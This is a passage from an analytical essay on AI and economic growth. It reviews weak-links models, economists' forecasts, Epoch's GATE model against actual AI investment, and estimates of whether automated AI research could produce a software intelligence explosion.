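The claim that automation adds little therefore holds when a third of the economy is automated, but fails somewhere above three quarters, or at a lower share if people can change jobs easily. It also fails if σ is close to 1, because the gain from making any group of tasks infinitely productive grows without limit as σ approaches 1.

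Studies of how easily capital replaces labour have mostly found elasticities of substitution (σ) below 1. Jones and Tonetti cited estimates from 0.3 to 0.7, while Erdil and Besiroglu cited a range of 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti treated such figures as an upper limit for σ, because part of the measured substitution comes from machines taking over new tasks. They also pointed out that computers' share of business income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to about 3%, even though computing power grew enormously. One would expect this if computing were a poor substitute for everything else. Spending on AI has so far risen as its price has fallen, but the AI market is much smaller and newer.

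### The speed of automation

Jones and Tonetti also used the past to estimate how fast the remaining human tasks might disappear. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in several industries and judge how far machines had taken over each one. By its estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Combining this with official statistics, they calculated that machines had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. If no more tasks had passed to machines after 1950, productivity growth would have been at least 87% lower.

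They called this use of ChatGPT "heroic", and the results depend on it. If machines took over tasks half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum advantage of machines would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1.

In their projections, automation speeds up research, which in turn speeds up automation. They ran the model once with machines improving at the same pace as private business as a whole, and once with all machines improving as fast as those in the computer industry.

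| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth by 2040 | a little over 2% | almost 10% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | infinite before 2060 |
| If 3% of tasks always need people | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% | Growth eventually falls to 0.5% |

In the first case, incomes in 2060 are only 13% above the old trend. Whether machines eventually take over every task makes no visible difference for 75 years, so growth statistics from the 2020s cannot show whether they will.

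The slow speed-up comes from the assumed rate of automation as much as from the weak links. When capital's share of income is stable, output per person in the model grows roughly as follows, where x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year:

growth = workers' own improvement + x/(1 − σ)

If workers improve by 0.5% a year and σ is 0.3, growth is about 3% when x is 1.7%, the starting rate in the first simulation, and about 6% when x is 4%, as in the second. For growth to reach 30%, machines would have to take over about 21% of the remaining human tasks every year, halving the number left in a little over three years. Explosive growth is therefore possible with weak links, but it requires automation about five times faster than the computer industry has managed.

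### Replies to the weak-links argument

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecast growth of 30% or more by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest case of the version of the model it reviewed, because the blogger expected automation to come earlier. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also drew on Jones and Tonetti's work, and attributed the disagreement between the two camps largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks.

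Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at OpenAI, made the sharpest version of the complaint in *Taking AGI Literally*, a 2026 draft. He defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do every task any human can do, including physical work through robots. If such AI is interchangeable with workers, people are no longer a bottleneck in any task. He therefore read the papers on bottlenecks as forecasts that AGI is decades away, and asked why the economists who wrote them were so confident of that. Jones and Tonetti's own model supports his first point, since its growth becomes explosive once machines can do everything.

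Cunningham supposed there were 100 million AI workers and that their number doubled every year. Once AI workers made up most of the workforce, total labour would nearly double every year too. With labour's share at two thirds, doubling labour multiplies output by 2^(2/3), or about 1.6, before any investment in new equipment, though his draft gives a rise of only a third. As equipment caught up, output would double every year.

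He also tested the objection that companies adopt new technology slowly. Suppose potential output doubles every year, but actual output closes only 3.5% of the gap each year. At that rate, half the effect of a new technology takes about 20 years to arrive. Growth would still be 3.5% in the first year, 10% in the second, 21% in the third, 37% in the fourth and 56% in the fifth, so slow adoption would postpone explosive growth by only about three years. This result depends on the economy closing the same fraction of the gap every year, even when the gap is many times the size of the economy. Past technologies whose adoption economists have studied are weak evidence that it can, because their potential did not double every year.

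Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, defended the slower view in a 2023 debate with Besiroglu in the magazine *Asterisk*. Cunningham lists Clancy's reasons as slow automation of tasks, the time experiments take, and regulation. Besiroglu and Erdil address automation and regulation directly in their review. Slow experiments matter less to their argument because digital workers could multiply output using existing technology. But if experiments stayed slow, growth would fade once everyone lived as the rich do now, which is much of what Benjamin Jones had argued in his review of Davidson.

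Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) framed the disagreement as a question about human tasks, which they ranked by how much computation they require. If there is a most difficult task, growing computing power eventually lets AI do everything, and wages collapse. If there are always enough harder tasks, people keep working and wages can rise indefinitely. Nobody has measured which is true. In Korinek's model of a fully automated economy, productivity can grow by more than 18% a year, which is very fast but well below 30%.

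### What economists and AI researchers forecast

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Respondents forecast US GDP growth, first overall and then for each of three scenarios of what AI could do by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory.

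The table gives the median forecasts of yearly growth over the five years to each date.

| Group | 2030, overall | 2050, overall | 2030, rapid AI progress | 2050, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

No group's median growth forecast is close to 30%, even after 20 years with AI better than people at most tasks. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average. Their median forecast under that scenario also has a fairly narrow range, with a 10% chance of growth above 7% in 2050.

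Weak links alone cannot explain such low numbers. If AI took over 90% of work between 2030 and 2050, output would become 2.7 times as large even with an elasticity of 0.3 and nobody changing jobs. That would add about 5 percentage points a year to growth, while the median economist's forecast added one point. Economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption, as with electricity and personal computers. In the rapid scenario, they expected workers to use generative AI in only 62% of working hours by 2050.

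Cunningham had reached a different view in October 2025, after collecting forecasts of AI's effect on growth. "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics," he wrote. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variation in economists' forecasts for 2030 into its sources, and concluded that economists disagree mainly about economics. Individual uncertainty accounted for about 84% of the variation, disagreement about growth within a given AI scenario for 16%, and disagreement about which scenario would happen for only 0.3%.

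That conclusion follows partly from the fact that nearly all the respondents expected AI to have little effect on growth. Their disagreement about AI therefore makes little difference to their forecasts. Two economists might give the rapid scenario chances of 7% and 20%, roughly the range of the middle half of the group. If both expect growth of 3.5% in that scenario and 2.5% otherwise, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.13 percentage points. If both expected 30% growth in the rapid scenario, the gap would be 3.6 points.

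The survey has other limits, some of which Karger and colleagues raised. Only 121 of the 4,866 experts they invited are in the final sample. The survey page showed past growth prominently, which may have anchored the answers. Respondents may also have understood "rapid" in different ways, although their written reasons suggest they mostly did not. Cunningham criticised the survey in his 2026 draft. He thought the rapid scenario was close to his own definition of AGI and could not see how it would add so little over two decades.

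The forecasts line up better when sorted by how much work their authors assume AI will do.

| Forecast | What AI does | Effect on yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | About 5% of tasks, somewhat more cheaply | Adds about 0.07 points to productivity growth |
| Aghion and Bunel | A larger share of existing tasks | Adds 0.5 to 1.3 points to productivity growth |
| Median economist, Karger and colleagues | Surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 | 3.5% growth in 2050 |
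| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry case | Takes over tasks steadily, and eventually all of them | Almost 10% growth in 2040 |
| Korinek | All work | Productivity growth above 18% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Most or all work | About even odds of growth above 30% |

Acemoglu disagrees with Erdil and Besiroglu mainly about AI. The survey's economists are the exception. They accepted the premise of very capable AI and still forecast nearly normal growth, so the disagreement in their case is about economics, above all adoption.

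In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of experts gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the survey's respondents had, but its economic forecasts were almost the same as theirs.

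## Epoch's GATE model against actual growth and investment

Erdil and Besiroglu's review considered what would happen to growth if AI could do most jobs, but did not calculate how quickly AI would get there or how much people would spend to speed it up. In March 2025, Epoch AI released a model that calculates both, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE). It started as a prototype by Erdil, and anyone can run it on Epoch's website with their own assumptions. Under the default assumptions, AI investment is $25 trillion in 2025 and world growth reaches 23% in 2027, so the model's results can already be partly checked against actual data.

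In GATE, investment buys computing power, which lets AI do more tasks. This automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more investment.

### How the loop works

GATE measures computing power as effective compute, which here covers the whole stock of AI chips and not just one training run. In Epoch's technical paper, *GATE* (2025), a dollar spent at the start of 2025 buys chips that can do about 10^18 FLOP a year. Failures and obsolescence remove 30% of the stock each year. Research improves both chips and software. Better software makes every existing chip more productive, while a better chip design helps only with chips made afterwards. If S is software efficiency, then

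growth rate of S = constant × (research spending)^0.14 / S^0.32

Ten times the research spending makes software improve only 1.4 times as fast, and each doubling of efficiency slows further progress by about a fifth.

The next step turns computing power into automation. If C is the effective compute of the largest training run, C₁ the level at which AI begins to take over more tasks and C₂ the level at which it can do them all, then

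share of tasks AI can do = starting share + (1 − starting share) × (log C − log C₁) / (log C₂ − log C₁)

Between C₁ and C₂, every tenfold increase in compute therefore adds the same number of percentage points to the share of tasks automated. The default for C₂ is 10^36 FLOP, the same as in Davidson's takeoff model. A trained AI can also do somewhat harder tasks if it runs for longer. In the paper's example, running it 100 times longer has the same effect as a tenfold larger training run.

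Chips that are not busy with training run "digital workers" on the tasks AI can do:

digital workers on a task = computing power assigned to the task / computing power each worker needs

A digital worker counts the same as a human one. GATE combines the work done on all tasks into a single quantity of labour, and combines that with buildings and machines:

labour = [average over all tasks of (people + digital workers)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

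output = A × labour^0.65 × capital^0.35

The substitution parameter, ρ, determines how much a scarce task holds back the rest. Its default is −0.65, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. Epoch took roughly the midpoint of the range of elasticities that Erdil and Besiroglu had cited. GATE holds A, the technology of the rest of the economy, constant, so AI raises output in the model only by adding workers.

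In GATE, an imaginary planner decides how much to invest. The planner runs the world economy for the benefit of a typical household, knows in advance how much compute each task will take, and values next year's well-being about 5% less than this year's. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, chip research and software research, and divides the chips between training and running AI. That leaves five free choices a year, or 800 over the 160 years for which Epoch solves the model. The program starts with a guess for all 800 and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that improves the household's lifetime well-being, a method called gradient descent. It reports roughly the first 80 years.

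### What the model produced

Epoch AI's announcement *GATE* (2025) reported simulated growth of 2 to 20 times the usual 3% a year while automation was under way. The model's planner immediately put about 20% of world output into AI, which Epoch called unrealistic.

Three months later, Potlogea and Ho (2025) described the results in more detail in *AI and explosive growth redux*. In the model, growth could pass 20% a year when AI could do only 30% of tasks, and 30% a year when it could do about 50 to 70%. They had expected the remaining human tasks to hold growth back more than this.

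The 30% figure is easy to misread because growth depends on the speed of automation, as in Jones and Tonetti's model. If AI does a share f of tasks at almost no cost and people move to the others, GATE's equations multiply output by 1/(1 − f)^1.65 before anyone builds more equipment. Raising f from 30% to 38% in one year therefore increases output by about 22%, compared with 2.4% for a rise from 30% to 31%. GATE's growth is so high because its planner automates several per cent of the world's work every year.

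The planner can move that fast partly because it can put any number of the world's chips into a single training run. The model's default is that the largest run at the start of 2025 had used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A million H100s, the Nvidia chips on which Epoch based its prices, could do 600 times as much in a year, and companies had already bought several million chips of that class. In reality, those chips belonged to rival companies, which used many of them to serve customers.

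Potlogea and Ho considered the results far too aggressive, and called 23% growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely". They tried three brakes:

- AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so the planner acts as if each research dollar did the work of ten cents.
- Investors give a 50% chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30% of tasks.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over never find other work.

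With all three brakes on, growth in the model was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew in their best years. It became explosive around full automation. Potlogea and Ho concluded that it is unreasonable to be nearly certain either that explosive growth will happen or that it won't. They presented GATE as a source of qualitative insight, and Epoch AI warns that the model's outputs depend on its assumptions and are not Epoch's own forecasts.

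### Investment and growth since 2024

Charles Fitzgerald, a former Microsoft manager, adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta every quarter. His *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which was 84% more than a year earlier and 84% of their spending in all of 2024. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* gives forecasts from the research firm TrendForce for a wider group that adds Oracle and four Chinese companies.

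| Year | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta | Nine cloud companies | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $250 billion | – | 0.2% |
| 2025 | about $400 billion | $465 billion | 0.3–0.4% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $720–740 billion | $957 billion | 0.6–0.8% |
| 2027 (forecast) | about $1 trillion | over $1.5 trillion | 0.8–1.2% |

The totals include some spending that has little to do with AI. Amazon, for example, spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud division. But the totals leave out companies such as xAI that build their own data centres.

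GATE's default AI investment for 2025 is about $25 trillion, or 24% of world output, which is 50 to 60 times what the companies in the table spent. If the nine companies' spending kept growing by 60% a year, the rate TrendForce forecasts for 2027, it would reach 24% of world output in about 2034. World saving is about 27% of output, according to the technical paper, so GATE's default would take nearly nine-tenths of it, leaving very little for houses, roads and ordinary factories unless people consumed much less.

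Actual investment is nevertheless large enough to show up in growth figures. *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (Estevao, 2026) reported that American investment in information-processing equipment and software rose by 16.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2025. Such investment is about 4% of GDP, so the rise added roughly 0.7 percentage points to growth before subtracting imported equipment. Worldwide, the nine companies' spending is due to rise by about $490 billion in 2026, or 0.4% of world output. Even if none of this increase replaced other investment or reflected higher prices, AI spending would account for about 0.4 of the roughly 3 percentage points of world growth.

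This growth comes from building data centres and would stop if spending levelled off, whereas GATE's growth comes from the work that AI does in them. According to the magazine version of Estevao's article, published by the IMF (2026), GDP figures overstate AI's immediate contribution because they count the huge spending on equipment, but understate its wider effect because they miss productivity gains elsewhere.

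If the world economy grew 23% in 2027, it would produce about $28 trillion more than in 2026, nearly the size of the American economy. Ordinary forecasts put growth that year close to 3%.

### The stock of AI chips

Computing power has grown faster than spending because each new generation of chips provides more computing power per dollar. In October 2026, Epoch estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In November, it estimated that the total capacity for running AI agents, across all chips sold to date, had risen 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and it expected this growth to slow.

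Counting chips instead of dollars makes the gap between GATE and reality look much smaller. GATE assumes that chip factories and data centres are hard to expand, so the cost of new computing power rises steeply with the speed of expansion. If x is the computing power bought in a year as a multiple of the existing stock, the default settings multiply the ordinary price by

[(1 + 2x)^4 − 1] / 8x

Adding as much computing power in a year as already exists (x = 1) costs ten times the ordinary price. If the world's AI chips were worth $200 billion at the start of 2025 and the planner spent the full $25 trillion on more of them, it would add about 2.3 times the existing stock, or some $460 billion worth at ordinary prices.

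Real buyers have not been so far behind. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, each year's new chips have about 1.5 times the computing power of all the chips sold before. By GATE's formula, they should have cost about 21 times the ordinary price, but they cost nowhere near that much. The model therefore seems to exaggerate the cost of rapid expansion, which inflates the $25 trillion figure. This calculation is rough because it depends on a guess about the value of the existing chips, but a stock worth $100 billion or $500 billion would give a multiple between 1.7 and 2.8.

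Supply has still been a constraint. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies delivered data-centre capacity late. Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, a sign that companies now have to reserve chips, buildings and energy far in advance.

Money is becoming a constraint too. The four companies' cash left after capital spending fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. It was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter. The planner in GATE can direct a quarter of world output into chips, but companies that want to spend more than they earn have to persuade lenders or shareholders to fund them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that it might be "more convenient" to spread the spending over 25 years, but that the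 opportunity would not wait.

### Why investors did not follow the model

Potlogea and Ho asked why nobody was investing $25 trillion in AI if the returns were so high. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that. Bringing full automation forward by one year would therefore be worth up to $50 trillion. On that view, a company or government could reasonably spend $25 trillion to bring it forward by six months.

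One explanation is that investors would receive far less than the whole gain, because competition passes much of it to customers and rivals copy ideas. Potlogea and Ho tested this with their brake on research, and the investment planned for 2025 barely changed. But the test is weaker than it looks, because with an exponent of 0.14, treating each research dollar as ten cents makes software progress seem only about 28% slower. The brake also doesn't reduce the profits from running digital workers, which are most of what the planner is investing for. If competition drove the price of AI work down to the cost of the chips, the owners of AI companies would earn little from automating the economy, however much everyone else gained.

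Uncertainty made more difference. When Potlogea and Ho combined the research brake with a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks, investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still about 40 times the actual figure. Investors may have been far more doubtful than that. If spending rose in proportion to the expected gain, actual spending of about $400 billion would be consistent with a 16% chance of full automation and investors receiving a tenth of the gain, neither of which is outlandish. This agrees with the evidence from interest rates, which rules out investors being confident that a boom is approaching but not their seeing a modest probability of one.

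GATE also leaves out most of the obstacles between a capable AI and extra output. In the model, digital workers need no robot bodies, so bricklaying and nursing require only computing power. Companies use AI on a task as soon as it is profitable, with no delay for retraining staff or changing how they work. Epoch acknowledged both omissions. Potlogea and Ho's other possible explanations were future regulation, heavy taxes on AI profits, and investors' habit of assuming that the world will stay normal.

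Potlogea and Ho could not identify the main reason investors were spending less than GATE's planner would. They still thought the results should make people somewhat more inclined to believe that the world was investing too little in AI, after allowing for the harm AI might do. Spending has nearly doubled since then, so companies have at least moved in the model's direction. But the argument relies on GATE having the value of automation roughly right, and investors' lower spending is some evidence that it does not. Potlogea and Ho partly accepted this when they wrote that investors might see flaws in the model.

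### Criticism from economists

Ben Golub, an economist at Northwestern University, reviewed GATE at Epoch AI's request. He called it an impressive achievement and recommended publication. He particularly liked the distinction between software, which improves all existing chips, and hardware, which improves only new ones. His main criticism was that ρ stays fixed. AI that now does routine work for experienced staff may later supervise or replace them, which would change the relation between people and AI during the period GATE simulates. He also doubted that it made sense to speak of accumulating workers. Chips and algorithms accumulate, but a "digital worker" exists only while a program is running.

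GATE leaves out the new tasks that appear as AI takes over old ones, such as taking part in trials of AI-designed drugs. Golub accepted that adding them might be beyond the paper's scope, but wanted a fuller discussion of how leaving them out affects the main predictions. He also questioned the idea that companies must be investing too little. AI research can spread useful knowledge, but it can lead to political instability or loss of control over weapons, and companies bear little of that harm. A planner who counted it might want slower development.

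The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed the model on their podcast in the spring of 2025. In the transcript, Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, both put the chance of growth of 20% or more in 2027 at about one in a thousand, before and after reading the paper. Benzell pointed out that such growth would have to include people who mine by hand in Africa or clean houses in India. Even if AI able to do all remote work arrived the next day, he argued, companies would have to automate every remote job, perhaps a quarter of all jobs, within two years to get anywhere near the forecast.

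Benzell also tried the website's most pessimistic settings and still got 10% growth in 2030. He thought a tool meant for exploring possible futures should be able to produce one without a boom. Fradkin found that changing one setting, the range of compute over which automation happens, delayed the boom from 2027 to 2028. Nobody has good evidence for what that range should be.

They disliked the single substitution parameter, ρ, which makes every pair of tasks equally substitutable, including hedge-trimming and bus-driving. Benzell expected a minority of irreplaceable tasks to hold the economy back, so he advised users to set ρ much lower than the default. He was also amused that the model begins with 10% of tasks already automated, and had no idea where that figure came from. According to the technical paper, Epoch chose it to make the model's spending on computing match actual spending,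 not by measuring what machines do.

Benzell objected most strongly to the planner. As AI takes over work, income moves from workers to the owners of capital, who may save more or less than workers do. Governments can also change national saving by running deficits. He wanted users to set the saving rate themselves. The rate matters because the loop depends on reinvestment, and much of the early growth comes from the planner investing a fifth or more of world output in AI.

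Benzell and Fradkin differed on whether real companies invest too much or too little. Benzell stressed waste, since several leading companies train similar models at the same time and GATE leaves out this duplication. Fradkin guessed that underinvestment was the larger problem, because inventors of widely useful technologies usually capture little of the benefit. They agreed that the model was useless for prediction but gave economists and AI researchers explicit assumptions to debate.

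### The view that GATE is too cautious

Potlogea and Ho reported the opposite complaint from some AI researchers, that GATE rules out a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster without needing more chips. In the model, software research depends on money from the whole economy, so a user can make software improve by several orders of magnitude within a year only by letting the entire economy grow by more than 1,000% a year. Advocates of a software explosion expect software to improve rapidly first, while the rest of the economy still looks normal.

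Holding A fixed is also conservative, because AI in GATE never invents a better battery or a cheaper way to build houses. Epoch left out such inventions partly because including them often led to infinite output, which the solving method cannot handle. GATE's growth therefore comes from more workers and equipment, without the increasing returns that drive explosive growth in Davidson's report and the 2023 review. According to the technical paper, models of this kind often predict that growth levels off after full automation.

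The starting rate of software progress was low as well. GATE begins with software efficiency roughly doubling every year, while Epoch's measurements have it tripling. Other simplifications make the model's progress too fast. It leaves out shortages of training data and treats more chips as equivalent to faster chips, although some training steps have to happen one after another. The paper cites work by Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph suggesting that delays in moving data could severely limit training runs beyond 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. GATE's default compute requirement for full automation is at least 100,000 times larger than that, though it includes gains from better software.

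### What Epoch's researchers have said since

Few people at Epoch believed GATE's dates. Erdil, who built the first version, argued in a 2025 podcast that AI would take another 30 to 35 years or more to speed up growth substantially, according to the AI-written *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*. His colleague Matthew Barnett expected it sooner. They disagreed mainly about how hard it would be to build AI that can act on its own for long periods, a difficulty that GATE reduces to a quantity of compute.

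Erdil and Barnett argued that most of AI's value would come from automating ordinary work across the economy, and that research and development had contributed only modestly to productivity growth between 1988 and 2020. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* contrasts this with the expectations of Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who see automated research as the main source of rapid growth. If Erdil and Barnett are right, AI's effect may spread gradually over years or decades. GATE also attributes growth to additional workers, but its projected effect is faster. In 2025 Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu left Epoch to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

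Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, and Yafah Edelman, its head of data, gave their own forecast of about 10% annual growth by 2035 in a podcast that Epoch AI published in September 2025. Sevilla predicted that economists would call this insanely high and AI researchers would call it insanely low. He added that his ability to forecast broke down by 2040.

Sevilla and Edelman's forecast for 2035 is less than half of GATE's figure for 2027, but it is still far above what most economists expect. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found forecasts that AI will add anywhere from 0.1% to 30% to yearly growth over the next decade. If growth rose evenly from 3% in 2025 to 10% in 2035, it would be about 3.7% in 2026 and 6.5% in 2030. Growth in 2026 looks closer to 3%, but this is only weak evidence against their forecast, since they did not claim that the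 rise would be even. Growth still near 3% in 2030 would be much harder to reconcile with it.

In October 2025 Jean-Stanislas Denain, Ho and Sevilla estimated that OpenAI had enough computing power to run tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks, according to the list of articles on Epoch AI's *Jaime Sevilla* page. In GATE's terms, OpenAI already had many workers for the tasks AI could do, but was limited by the number of those tasks.

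In its January report on the previous year's work, Epoch AI (2026) called GATE the most complete model of AI automation and the economy that it knew of, but said that realistic predictions would require fitting it to real data and adjusting its equations. For 2026, it planned a simpler interactive model that would extend current trends in AI revenue and computing power over the next few years.

Epoch's researchers have also become more interested in what happens between a breakthrough in AI and its effects. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Denain and Ho questioned the common claim that the world would become unrecognisable within a few years of AI automating AI research. Their example was Cotra's expectation of molecular nanotechnology and spacecraft near the speed of light, and they asked people to think harder about what building such things would take. A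 year earlier, Ho had written with Potlogea that he found confident sceptics of explosive growth increasingly puzzling. The two positions are compatible because GATE covers the path to full automation and includes almost nothing about physical construction afterwards.

Other 2026 articles in *Gradient Updates*, an Epoch AI newsletter in which staff give their own views rather than Epoch's, discussed whether computing power would run short and whether a lack of finance would hold back its growth. The newsletter published no update of GATE between May and August.

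## Models of a fully automated economy, 2025 to 2026

GATE's results depended on a guess about how much computing power it takes to automate each task. Davidson, who had moved to the research group Forethought, and Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving avoided that guess by assuming that AI could already do the work in question and calculating how fast progress or production could go from there. They also did not extrapolate past growth, so Garfinkel's doubts about the ancient figures do not affect their results.

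### The condition for a software intelligence explosion

Davidson began with AI research in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written with Daniel Eth. The paper concerns a company whose AI does all its research on a fixed stock of chips. If the AI doubles the efficiency of its own software, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who then improve the software further. But each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

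Eth and Davidson compared these effects using r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling the effort makes software four times as efficient. The chips can then run four times as many researchers, and progress speeds up. If r is 0.5, doubling the effort makes software only 1.4 times as efficient, so the number of researchers falls behind the rising difficulty and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, the pace stays the same.

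Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, derived the condition from an equation much like the one in Davidson's 2021 report:

growth rate of software = (research effort)^λ / (software level)^β

Here λ measures how much a larger research team speeds up the work, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. When AI does all the research, effort is proportional to the software level, so the growth rate is proportional to (software level)^(λ − β). The growth rate therefore rises as software improves if r, which is λ/β, is greater than 1. In Davidson's 2021 report, λ was 1 and β was 1 − φ. His φ of −2 for the whole economy gives an r of one third, and the φ of 0.85 he cited for machine-learning software gives an r of almost 7. Newer estimates of r for AI software are far lower and much closer to 1.

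### Estimates of r

Davidson and Houlden (2025) made the fullest attempt to estimate r in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They started from a measurement by Epoch AI and adjusted it five times.

| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| In computer vision, training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
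| Companies also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would no longer get ever larger machines to invent methods for | 1.7 |
| Improvements will be harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden gave r a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and thought it about 60% likely that progress would accelerate at first. The estimate is sensitive to the second step, where they multiplied by 2, a value between the 1.7 suggested by small experiments with AI and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human workers. Using 1.7 and keeping everything else the same lowers the final r to about 1.0, the threshold for acceleration.

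Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, Eth and senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, relied on Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of r for three branches of AI research. The central values run from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of the three branches the 90% range extends below 1. The data come from years when computing power was growing very fast, so some of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers may have come from bigger machines. In that case, r would be lower on a fixed stock of chips. But the estimates also mostly leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, and including these would raise r.

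### How much faster, and for how long

Davidson and Houlden simulated a company that replaces each researcher with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This gives the company 900 times as much thinking, but no more chips for experiments. They estimated that software progress would at first be about eight times as fast as in recent years, with a range from 2 to 32. They also assumed that r falls steadily as software approaches a limit, between a millionfold and a 10^16-fold improvement away.

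They put the chance of at least three years of AI progress happening within one year at about 60%, and the chance of at least ten years at about 20%. Recent AI progress has come from both more chips and better software, and they assume the two contributed roughly equally. Software alone would therefore have to make six years of its usual progress to deliver three years of overall AI progress.

With every setting in their formula at its median value, software doubles every 11 days at the start, compared with every three months today. The doublings get slightly faster until r falls below 1, after about seven of them, and then slow down. Software doubles about 25 times over the year, which is six years' worth at today's pace. A steady eightfold speed-up with no feedback would have produced 32 doublings. In the median case, then, the initial jump in research effort accounts for the three years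 of progress, and the feedback loop mostly determines how soon the speed-up fades. Only more favourable settings produce an explosion that sustains itself for long.

Chan and colleagues got a stronger feedback effect from similar values of r. In their calculation, each doubling of software takes about 76% as long as the one before, so the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half. The calculation leaves out any shortage of computing power. It also uses an average λ of 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace. That is hard to reconcile with their own remark that extra researchers duplicate one another's work. Davidson and Houlden allowed for both duplicated work and a shortage of computing power. With those allowances, the same r would make each doubling only about 6% shorter than the one before, and the pace would take about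 40 doublings to rise tenfold, compared with about nine for Chan and colleagues.

It therefore matters how far a shortage of chips would hold back AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, researchers and computing power replace each other easily, and a software explosion could happen. Their other model assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the largest AI systems. In that model the elasticity of substitution is close to zero, so extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra chips. Davidson and Houlden assumed an elasticity of 1, which lies between these results. The same data support both models, so choosing between them requires better evidence on how experiments work.

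### AI's share of AI research

All these estimates apply only once AI does all the research. Chan and colleagues collected AI companies' own reports of how close they are to that point. Anthropic reported that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Code is only part of research, so Anthropic also estimated how much of all its research and development AI completed with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

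If AI does 26% of research work, every task is necessary, and the staff move to the other 74%, research runs 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. By the same rule, an eightfold speed-up requires AI to do 87.5% of the work. Even 1.35 may be too high, because AI's share now includes some work that nobody would have paid a person to do, and that work doesn't free any researcher's time.

The increase from 1% to 26% in five months is still the best evidence that full automation of AI research could be near. Davidson's 2021 argument had no such figures. Chan and colleagues judged that the productivity gains had not reached the level needed for an explosion, though newer systems were probably approaching it. They also noted that OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

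A software explosion would not raise world output much by itself. Davidson calculated in 2021 that automating research is not enough for very fast growth in output while people still make the goods. Such growth would also require machines that do physical work.

### Robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, described a feedback loop in which robot factories build more robots and more factories. They expected it to start later than a software explosion and run more slowly, because physical work is harder to automate and building a factory takes longer than training an AI system.

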